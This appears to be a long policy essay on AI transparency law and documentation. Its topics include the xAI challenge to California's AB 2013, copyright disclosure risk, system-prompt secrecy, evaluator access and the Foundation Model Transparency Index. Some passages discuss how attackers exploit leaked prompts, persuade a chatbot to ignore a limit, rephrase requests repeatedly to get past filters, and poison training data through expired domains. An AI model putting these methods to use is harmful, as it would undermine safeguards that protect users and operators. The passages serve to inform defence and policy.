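On the takings claim, the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company can't describe a secret in a public filing without losing it, but courts accept such details under seal, so xAI could have shown the judge a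 specific example in private.

The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Much depended on how strictly the judge would examine the law, and there were three candidates:

| Standard | What the state must show | Who favours it for AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
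| The test from the *Zauderer* case | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, justified and not unduly burdensome | Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology |

Laws that make a company speak directly to the public generally face strict scrutiny in California's federal courts, unless the speech is commercial. Bernal concluded that the summaries probably are commercial speech, because they inform people who are deciding whether to use a product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints his reasoning. He wrote that a consumer might want to know whether a model had learned from certain medical data, and that there is nothing political about that. The phrase about biased data that xAI had quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the law or a legislator.

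Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim. Further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law demands more than it needs to. xAI could point to the low grades the AI Accountability Lab gave EU summaries for usefulness. California could answer that many of those grades are low because developers left out information that the form requires.

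The vagueness claim fared worst. The judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and that a list of twelve topics gives fair notice even if it isn't exhaustive. He left open whether the law covers all data used in development or only data used in training. This ambiguity is real, since a developer might collect and test many datasets but reject most of them.

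The court decided only that xAI hadn't met the high standard for emergency relief. The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) emphasises that the court "was not blessing the law's constitutionality".

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In May it told the court that California had asserted no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which Bernal himself had considered insufficient. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company accused him of speculating that the state might come up with something better later. California responded in July that transparency was "an important governmental interest", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. xAI's reply in September added that even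 a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect.

At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The law is weak on this point because its list of twelve topics follows the words "including, but not limited to", so a developer that covers all twelve can't be certain it has disclosed enough. California could narrow the law without harming its purpose by treating the list as complete.

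Popular AI reports that the Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his court during the appeal. AB 2013 remains in force, and no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. The coming ruling may settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

The court's reasoning could matter more than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling broad enough to undermine other disclosure laws. Hattingh is less worried about laws such as California's SB 53, because they address catastrophic risks and exempt trade secrets. But the trade secret exemption would not protect SB 53 from a free speech ruling. If the court held that a factual report about an AI system is subject to strict scrutiny, a state would have to meet that standard for every report it required, whether or not the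 report contained a trade secret.

### How copyright suits reward silence

A developer that names its data sources may be giving rightsholders the evidence they need to sue it. US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each registered work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of any loss. For a list of half a million books, the possible damages range from $375 million to $75 billion. If the developer publishes only "books and other text", an author must find another reason to suspect that a particular novel is in the data, then pay lawyers to get the records.

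Companies rarely give this reason in public, but Meta employees put it in writing. Filings in a lawsuit by a group of authors include an email in which a Meta product director listed ways to reduce the risk of training on LibGen, a large pirate library. One was not to disclose that Meta had used LibGen.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* revealed far more about Anthropic's data than the company's model cards had. In a June 2025 order, Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from a dataset called Books3 and two pirate libraries, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. It also kept pirated copies that it had decided not to use for training.

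Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission, and that Anthropic could lawfully scan books it had bought. He also ruled that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, to settle the claims over the pirated copies.

Good records made the claim easier to bring. Alsup allowed the authors to sue as a group over the copies from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, whose catalogues helped to identify the books. He left out Books3 because its records were much poorer. A cynical developer could conclude that it should keep as few records as possible. The ruling also gives an honest developer a reason to disclose, because the outcome depended on how the company had acquired the books. A company that had bought and scanned its whole collection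 could say so at much less risk.

Litigation is a slow and unreliable substitute for disclosure. In another copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. In September 2026 the judge told Meta's lawyers that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Voluntary summaries deserve at least as much scepticism as this answer, which Meta gave under court supervision.

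A more respectable version of the legal argument is that courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted works is lawful, so a developer could face ruinous claims over something that judges later allow. The authors suing Meta lost on fair use and asked to appeal because rulings on the question already diverge, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The Third Circuit appeals court has since ruled against a defunct legal research start-up. It stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in cases that do.

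A careful lawyer would advise silence because of this uncertainty, but that doesn't justify silence to a writer whose book is in the dataset. She can't ask a court to settle the question unless she knows that the developer used her work. This reason for withholding conflicts more directly with the purpose of disclosure than any other.

### Whether prompts need to be secret

Most companies keep their system prompts private, partly for security. An attacker who knows the exact wording of a rule can look for cases it doesn't cover, or write a message that imitates the company's own instructions. The prompt also shows which tools the model can use, and so what an attacker could gain by controlling it. Without the prompt, an attacker has to discover these things by trial and error, which takes time and may attract attention.

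OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used advice on software security, includes prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the main risks in language model applications, but it advises that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit. If only the prompt enforces the limit, a customer who persuades the model to ignore the limit can exceed it. The bank should enforce the limit in separate software, so that it hardly matters who reads the prompt. Passwords and access keys should not be in the prompt at all.

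Cryptographers have long designed systems on the assumption that an attacker knows everything except the key. This approach fits language models less well, because a rule in a prompt only makes some answers more likely and doesn't strictly allow or block them. Some rules, such as one about how to talk to a distressed person, also have no equivalent in ordinary software. Keeping those rules secret might add a little protection.

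A popular product's system prompt rarely stays secret for long, though. Pliny, for example, appears to have leaked the Fable 5.2 prompt. Determined attackers are the people most likely to look for leaked copies, while an ordinary user who wants to know why Claude won't discuss something is more likely to rely on what the company publishes. Secrecy therefore tends to keep the prompt from ordinary users rather than from attackers.

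Anthropic has published its core prompts since August 2024, and no major attack is publicly known to have depended on them. This is encouraging, but it can't prove that publication is safe, because attackers wouldn't necessarily reveal what they had read. Anthropic also leaves out the tool definitions and most of the other text, which may be the parts an attacker wants. And there is no good comparison, because rivals' secret prompts have leaked. The record shows that a company can publish general rules of behaviour for more than two years without an obvious disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of publishing everything.

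Security can also be a reason to withhold lists of websites. In a 2023 paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues showed that some addresses in public image datasets belonged to expired domains that anyone could buy. For about $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in one such dataset. Someone with a list of the sites a developer uses most could check it for expired domains. But outsiders could also use the list to warn the developer, and Hattingh gives the risk of such poisoning as one reason to disclose sources. A developer can remove expired domains before publishing the list, and should check whether the remaining sites have changed owners before crawling them again.

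### Gaming a safeguard

The case for secrecy is stronger for filters, because an attacker can try again and again. Take a filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests, and an attacker who sends 100 different versions of one. If each has the same independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learned from each failure would do better than this. Anything that makes failures more informative therefore helps the attacker. A notice that a filter has blocked a request provides some information, but a numerical score would provide much more, because the attacker could see which changes of wording brought the request closer to passing.

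Anthropic applied this reasoning fully when it hid a limit on Fable 5. An attacker whose answers get worse without notice can't easily tell whether they have triggered a safeguard, so they don't know what to change, but an honest engineer can't easily tell either. The company could instead have made repeated probing harder, for example by limiting accounts that trigger the same filter many times. That would restrict people who behave like attackers, while other users would get a visible notice.

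Disclosing how models are tested also creates a risk of gaming, because a test loses its value once its answers are in the training data. This justifies keeping test questions private, but it is also a reason to be more open about the training data. In MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group supporting California points out that undisclosed data can hide "benchmark contamination", which makes a model look better than it is. A customer comparing test scores would want to know whether the developer had searched its data for the test questions.

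Secrecy can also hide a missing safeguard. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from an advocacy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best protection against misuse of a model for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Unless a developer discloses whether it removed such data, nobody outside the company knows. The developer can name the subjects it removed and report test results from before and after the removal, without listing the documents.

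### Privacy and contracts

Privacy is a strong reason not to publish a dataset. Training data can include people's conversations, addresses and medical details, and publishing it would expose them to many more people. In November 2025, after a court ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, the company called this an "invasion of user privacy". The court addressed the concern by having OpenAI remove identifying details and by restricting who could see the rest.

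None of this applies to a summary, because a developer can answer California's and the EU's questions about personal data without exposing anybody. The people whose privacy is at stake also need the answers most, since they may want to change a setting or ask the company to delete their data. The only real conflict is over lists of domains, because a small personal website's address may include its owner's name. A developer could leave such sites out of the list and let their owners ask about them privately.

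Confidentiality clauses can protect suppliers as well as developers. A publisher that has sold its archive to one AI company may not want the next buyer to learn the price, and a data broker may regard its customer list as its main asset. A developer that broke a promise of confidentiality would find it harder to license data and might return to scraping. The European Commission gave some weight to these interests when it let developers omit licensors' names.

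But developers help to write these contracts. Confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, and a developer that knows a disclosure law is coming can insist on that exception. Developers can also name a partner without revealing the terms, as OpenAI has done in its announcements about news publishers. A contract is a good reason to withhold a price, and sometimes a name, but it doesn't excuse a developer from disclosing that it licensed data or whether payment affects how its chatbot ranks sources.

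The position is different when a customer writes the system prompt. A hospital that builds an assistant on Claude may include its own procedures in the prompt, and Anthropic shouldn't publish them. Patients who want to know the instructions have to ask the hospital.

### Confidential access for outside assessors

When information is too sensitive to publish but still needs to be checked, courts let a few people inspect it under restrictions. xAI cited a 2024 order in a copyright suit brought by authors against OpenAI as evidence that training data are valuable secrets. The order also shows a way to protect them, since it let the plaintiffs' representatives examine OpenAI's data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access.

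Developers have begun to offer safety researchers something similar. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access its own employees have. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

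OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
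| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Independent |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Delay | Not among the announced terms | OpenAI can request one |

These arrangements are worth much more than an ordinary consultancy because the assessors have the right to publish. A company that hires an expert and controls the report can withhold unfavorable findings. If METR finds that Anthropic's account of a safeguard is false, Anthropic can remove a sensitive detail but not the conclusion. Much still depends on how the company uses its power to redact. OpenAI's assessors are more exposed to redaction than METR is at Anthropic, because "confidential information" could cover almost anything inside a company. Readers could better judge how a company had used this power if each report marked the redactions and gave the general reason for them.

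The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is. A bank examiner works for a regulator and can't be dismissed by the bank, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish something that could end the relationship, even without any threat. Having several assessors at OpenAI may reduce this risk, because one that stayed silent about a serious problem might be embarrassed if another reported it.

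All these assessors also specialise in AI safety or in how models work internally. They are well qualified to check whether a filter performs as described or whether a published prompt matches the running one, but they are not an obvious choice to search a dataset for a songwriter's lyrics. A similar arrangement for copyright might give an independent body access to the data and let it answer rightsholders' questions with a yes or no, without the developer having to publish the dataset. Developers are unlikely to offer this without a legal requirement, because it would produce evidence for lawsuits against them.

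### Applying the tests to five items

Three questions help to separate a sound reason for withholding from a convenient one:

- What could a rival or an attacker do with this item that they can't do already?
- Who needs it, and for what decision?
- Would a less detailed version or a confidential check meet that need?

**Crawled domains.** Developers mostly crawl the same public web, so a published list of domains could show a rival only a few sites it had missed. Nvidia and Adobe appear to have published usable lists. Website owners need the names to find out whether a developer took their pages. Fear of lawsuits isn't a good reason to withhold them, because the EU list is partly meant to help rightsholders.

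**Data mixing proportions** are the shares of code, books, web pages and other material in the training data. A developer may spend heavily on experiments to find the best mixture, and a competitor could quickly copy the result if it were published. Few outsiders need the exact figures. Someone who wants to know how well a model will handle Welsh would learn more from a test in Welsh and a rough range for the amount of Welsh text than from the exact figures.

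Attackers can often extract behaviour rules from the model or download a leaked copy. Users need the rules to understand why a model refuses a request or leaves something out, and a summary tends to omit the details that matter, as Anthropic's summary of its memory rules did. A company could still withhold a short passage if it had a specific reason to expect harm and said that it had withheld something.

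A filter's threshold alone helps an attacker only a little, but it helps much more in combination with the scores the filter assigns. Almost no one else can use the fact that a filter acts at a score of 0.7. Users need to know which subjects the filter covers and how often it blocks harmless requests, which an assessor can measure without revealing the threshold.

**Base model name.** If a developer discloses the name, a competitor might try the same base, but that loss is small and usually temporary. Customers need the name to check the licence and known flaws, and regulators need it to find out where the training data came from. No vaguer description would work, since "an open-weight model" could mean any of hundreds. Cursor's experience suggests that a curious user may find the name anyway.

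| Item | Best reason to withhold | Does it hold? | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled domains | Trade secrets | No, with rare exceptions for personal sites | The list, with crawl dates |
| Data mixing proportions | Trade secrets | Yes, for exact figures | Broad ranges in public, exact figures to an assessor |
| Behaviour rules in a prompt | Security | Rarely | Full text, with any omission marked |
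| Filter thresholds | Gaming | Yes | Subjects and error rates in public, thresholds to an assessor |
| Base model name | Trade secrets | No | Name and exact version |

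## Choosing a standard for model documentation

Documentation formats for AI models were developed separately for regulators, customers, programmers and researchers, and a company that sells a large model in both Europe and the United States may need several. Most formats describe the model but not the product that uses it.

### The EU's Model Documentation Form

Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to complete a *Model Documentation Form* for each model and keep it up to date. The form is separate from the public training data summary. It is intended for the AI Office, national authorities, and companies that build the model into their own products. Those companies receive their part without asking, while the authorities have to request theirs through the AI Office and can request only what they strictly need for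 a stated purpose.

Each group receives the same facts at a different level of detail:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name and version | Name and version | Name and version |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
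| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Reasons for the main training choices | About 200 words | About 200 words | Nothing |
| Evidence that the model is authentic | Yes, if available | Yes, if available | Nothing |

Giving the AI Office more detail than the public is a sensible way to handle trade secrets. A developer that ticks "over 10 trillion tokens" in its public summary has to give the AI Office a specific figure, such as 1.5 × 10¹³. The form for the AI Office also has room for some of the reasons Orr wants developers to give for their choices, but the people affected by those choices can't read them.

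In the last row, customers are the only readers who don't get the evidence. This is odd, because the evidence can be a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files, which a customer could use to check that a hosting company had supplied the right weights.

The form has no fields for system prompts, filters or retrieval. A company building a biology assistant on a Fable model would learn the model's maximum input length and find a link to the acceptable use policy, but the form doesn't require Anthropic to mention that a filter blocks much of biology. Omitting system prompts that customers write is defensible because the form documents a model, which can go into many products. That reason doesn't justify omitting filters that Anthropic applies to every request through its API.

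Developers have to document their models even if they don't sign the code. Meta has not signed it and xAI signed only the safety chapter, so they have to document similar facts in some other way. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that open-source models are generally exempt unless they pose systemic risk, the EU's term for dangers from the most capable models. The AI Office's power to impose fines extends to older models in August 2027, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But the office sees a documentation form only if it requests one, so an error could go unnoticed for years.

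The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, objects that signatories don't have to publish their documentation, and wants the code to require public reporting. Publishing the parts that customers already receive would be an easy start, because a large developer sends those to so many companies that they are hardly secret.

### Reports on frontier models in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk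 and describe the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

SB 53 requires reports only for models above a compute threshold. If Anthropic counted operations as the law does for the figures it gave in December, most of its 2026 Claude models didn't need a report. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a company could lawfully disclose less about a model below the threshold.

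Nobody approves a report before publication. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company big enough to face the penalty. Two of the law's other rules may matter more. Developers cannot make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a careless sentence in a system card can now be unlawful. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A similar redaction rule would suit published system prompts.

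New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days under SB 53, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. Neither law requires a developer to name a base model or describe its training data, so a company could comply fully with both without disclosing anything about provenance.

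### Machine-readable component lists

Software companies list the parts of their programs so that they can quickly identify every affected product when someone finds a flaw in a shared library. The two main formats for these lists are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added support for AI models and datasets in 2024. The House committee chairs who investigated Chinese models recommended this kind of list.

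If Cursor had published one for Composer 2, the entry for the model could have begun like this in CycloneDX:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Composer 2",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "Kimi K2.5"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

A customer's software could have read the "ancestors" field and checked the name against a list of licences or known flaws, without anyone having to inspect network traffic.

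Component lists can also describe a whole product, which most of the other formats can't. A filter can have its own entry, a prompt can appear as a file, and CycloneDX can list outside services, such as a search provider. But these entries are optional, and neither SPDX 3.0 nor CycloneDX 1.6 has a standard field for a system prompt. Two companies could therefore record the same setup so differently that software couldn't compare the records.

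A validator can check that a list follows the format, but not that its contents are true. If an entry includes a fingerprint of the model's files, anyone who has the files can check them against it. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, customers have to trust the list. A developer faces no penalty for leaving out an ancestor model unless a contract or law imposes one.

### Two tests of openness

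A developer that releases its weights may want to call the model open source. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the accepted definition for software since 1998, published the *Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the parameters and the code for training and running the system, under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share them. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and state where to get any data that others can obtain.

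The definition doesn't require developers to release the training data itself. Critics objected that nobody can fully study a model without its data. The organisation replied that some data, such as medical records, can't lawfully be shared, and that a stricter rule would leave almost no open-source AI in fields that depend on such data. Even without that requirement, Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed when the organisation tested them against the definition, while OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from EleutherAI passed.

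The Linux Foundation's *Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) grades releases in three classes instead of passing or failing them. The lowest requires the architecture, final parameters and basic documentation. The middle class adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the training data and a research paper. Developers fill in the assessment themselves, and others can dispute it.

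A developer that fails either test loses only the label. Meta has called its Llama models open source for years despite the Open Source Initiative's objections. The label has some legal value in the EU because of the exemption for open-source models. But the AI Act uses its own, looser criteria, so a model can avoid the documentation duty without meeting the definition.

### Comparing the standards

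The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scoring system rather than a format, but companies have used its list of 100 items as a template for reports, so it belongs in the comparison.

| Standard | Base model | Training data | System prompt | Filters | Model switching | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU form | Name and version | Types, amounts, methods | None | None | None | None |
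| SB 53 and RAISE reports | None | None | None | Only as safeguards against catastrophic risk | None | None |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Name and version | Named datasets | Optional | Optional | None | Optional |
| Open Source AI Definition | None | Detailed description | None | None | None | None |
| Model Openness Framework | None | Description; the data itself in the highest class | None | None | None | None |
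| Transparency Index | 1 item | 20 items | 1 item | A few items on safeguards | None | None |

The standards in the table cover model switching least, followed by retrieval and system prompts. They cover filters slightly better because filters can count as safety measures, but no standard requires developers to report how often a filter blocks harmless requests. The table omits the one strong requirement on system prompts, which is in the safety chapter of the EU code and requires developers of the most capable models to give their system prompt to the AI Office confidentially.

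The gaps exist because model cards and datasheets described things that a developer finishes and releases, and most later standards kept that assumption. A system prompt or a switching rule has no release date in the same sense, and it often belongs to a different team from the one that trained the model.

The choice is fairly simple for a small developer such as Larkfield, the imaginary Dublin start-up. Larkfield used roughly one eight-hundredth of SB 53's compute threshold, so it does not need to produce the California and New York reports. It does need EU documentation, and the official form is the easiest way to produce it. A component list is worth adding if business customers ask for one. If Larkfield sells its own chatbot, it will also have to design a prompt log and a description of its filters, with little help from any standard.

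### Model cards on Hugging Face

The model card is still the most widely used format. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards collected from Hugging Face in October 2022. 44.2% of the site's model repositories had a card, but those repositories accounted for about 90% of downloads. Most cards described training, but sections on limitations and evaluation each appeared in fewer than one in five. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that the new cards were moderately associated with more downloads afterwards.

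Those figures are four years old, and the site is now much larger. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models and traced how developers fine-tuned one from another. It found that model cards tend to get shorter in later generations and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences also drifted towards more permissive terms, often in breach of the original model's licence. Someone who reads only the latest model's card may therefore be misinformed about what they are allowed to do with the model.

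*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) reports that models with meaningful information about their training data made up about 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. A rise in the number of model cards would therefore be poor evidence that disclosure has improved.

### The Transparency Index

The index has the broadest evidence on what large developers disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues describe the latest edition in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It has 100 indicators, each worth one point:

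- 34 on how the company built the model, including data, compute and cost
- 30 on the model itself, including its properties, tested abilities, risks and release
- 36 on its use, including usage policies, monitoring and the system prompt

The team contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for six more from public documents. Adobe, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The AI Accountability Lab hasn't published as good a test of consistency for its grades of EU summaries. Companies could respond to their initial scores, and their responses raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

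| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | 14 |

Companies disclosed least about how they built their models, scoring an average of 9.2 out of 34 points. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on this part. All 13 companies earned points for publishing terms of use and a change log, which was easy for them to do. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

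Every indicator counts equally, so a link to the terms of use earns as much as disclosing the size of the training data. A developer can earn the single point for system prompts by disclosing the default prompt for only one product, apparently even if that prompt leaves out the tool definitions. A developer that is contractually forbidden to disclose something can also generally earn the point by explaining that.

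A company's score partly reflects how much effort it put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for those that left it to the researchers. The researchers think this is mainly because companies can add facts that nobody outside could find, though less open companies are probably also less willing to take part. IBM's answers closely followed the sample answers the researchers supplied. IBM also had less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI would, since it put the total cost of one Granite model at only $10 million, and a rival would gain little from copying it.

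IBM, like Google, has a partnership with the Stanford centre that houses the index. The paper discloses this and states that it did not affect the results. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the company reports, so readers can check IBM's answers.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The headline result was that the average fell by 17 points in a year, after rising from 37 to 58 between the 2023 edition and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. But the index changed both its indicators and its companies, and the scores make it possible to separate out the effect of the companies:

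| Group | Average | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine that returned, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The five developers that dropped out had above-average scores, so their departure lowered the average by 2.6 points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 and lowered it by another 8.5. Almost two thirds of the fall therefore came from the change in which companies were graded. The average for the nine graded in both years fell by only 6.1 points.

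Even that smaller fall is hard to interpret. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 36 were revised and 55 were new. The researchers deliberately made some of them harder. For example, a company used to earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it trained for. Mistral alone accounts for about four of the 6.1 points. In 2024 it was graded on an open-weight model and wrote its own report. In 2025 it was graded on a closed model, and the researchers wrote the report.

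Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but withheld it in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM. Several important developers seem to have become more secretive, but the 17-point drop probably overstates the decline across the industry.

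Wan and colleagues published their paper in a journal in 2026, but a 2026 edition of the index does not seem to have appeared. The next edition should show whether the summaries that OpenAI, Google and others have published since August earn them points they lacked in 2025, because the team based its data indicators partly on the EU's training data template. Adobe and Nvidia, which declined to take part, have since published two of the better EU summaries, so participation is a poor predictor of what a company will disclose when the law requires it.

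### Prompt logs and cryptographic commitments

A dated log is the simplest way to fill the system prompt column. A useful entry would give the time a new prompt took effect, the products that receive it, the old and new wording, and the reason for the change. The software that deploys the prompt should publish the entry, because a log kept by hand can miss changes, as xAI's did.

A company that won't publish its whole prompt could still commit to the text. It would take the prompt *m*, add a long random number *r*, and run both through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a fingerprint of 256 bits:

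$$c=\mathrm{SHA256}(r\,\|\,m)$$

The company publishes *c* with the date and keeps *r* and *m* private. Outsiders can't work out the prompt from *c*, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that gives the same *c*. In a later dispute, the company shows *r* and *m* to a court or an assessor, who repeats the calculation. A match proves that the company had settled on exactly that text by that date.

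If xAI had published a fingerprint with every change to Grok, outsiders would have seen a fingerprint with no matching text in the log. They would have known the log was incomplete, even without learning what was missing.

The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses. Without it, anyone with a leaked prompt could compute the fingerprint and see whether the leak was genuine. A company that wanted to settle arguments about leaks, such as the one over Fable 5.2, could leave the number out. Even one wrong character in the leaked copy would make it fail the test, because it would change the whole fingerprint.

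Prompts also vary between users. A product with eight optional blocks for features such as memory and search has 2⁸ = 256 possible prompts. The company could commit to each block separately and publish eight fingerprints instead of 256. The scheme would exclude personal details, such as a user's saved memories.

The main weakness is that a dishonest company could commit to one prompt and run another. Apple has partly solved a similar problem for its Private Cloud Compute servers. It publishes fingerprints of the server software in a public log, and an iPhone sends data only to a server whose hardware attests that it runs software in the log. Extending this to a chatbot's prompt would take a lot of engineering. It would be much easier to let one of the assessors who already work inside OpenAI or Anthropic compare the running prompt with the published fingerprint on days the company doesn't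 choose.

### A register and a shared template

A public register would make the EU training data summaries easier to find. Each model's entry could give its developer, version, date, base model and a link to each required document. If the entry for Composer 2 linked to one for Kimi K2.5, anyone could see that Moonshot's summary was missing. EU law already provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, so the Commission has a precedent.

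A shared template would make the documents easier to compare. Hugging Face cards already begin with a short block of fixed fields, and researchers could trace families of models because developers filled in the one for the base model. Regulators could set similar fields for the public parts of the EU summary, the SB 53 report and a component list. Developers would then enter each fact once, and software would produce the different documents.

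A shared standard would also partly answer the objection about cost. The index gave companies four weeks to report on 100 indicators, and a start-up with twenty employees would struggle to do that for several regulators at once. Most of the burden comes from repeating the same facts in different formats and having lawyers approve each version. An automatic prompt log would cost very little after the first month. Measuring error rates for filters would cost more, at least for companies that don't already do it.

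The harder problem is getting developers to give informative answers rather than just complete the form. Anthropic answered 27 of the index's indicators by saying the information was proprietary. The EU summaries show that a developer can fill in a field and still tell a rightsholder nothing. Adding more fields might only produce more answers like these.

Random checks would probably help more than longer forms. Suppose a developer completes 100 fields, 10 of them falsely, and an assessor with full access checks 20 chosen at random. The probability of finding at least one false answer is:

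$$1-\frac{\binom{90}{20}}{\binom{100}{20}}\approx 90\%$$

The assessor would need access to internal records and could judge only whether an answer was true, not whether it was useful. But hardly anyone checks any of the 100 fields now, and a developer that expected such a check would have a strong reason to fill them all in accurately.

### Efforts to replace state laws

Companies that adopt these standards in the United States also have to guess which laws will last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. The order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every such move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws,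 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress can override them, and the administration asked it to in March 2026. Biometric Update reports that the White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would still leave states some authority.

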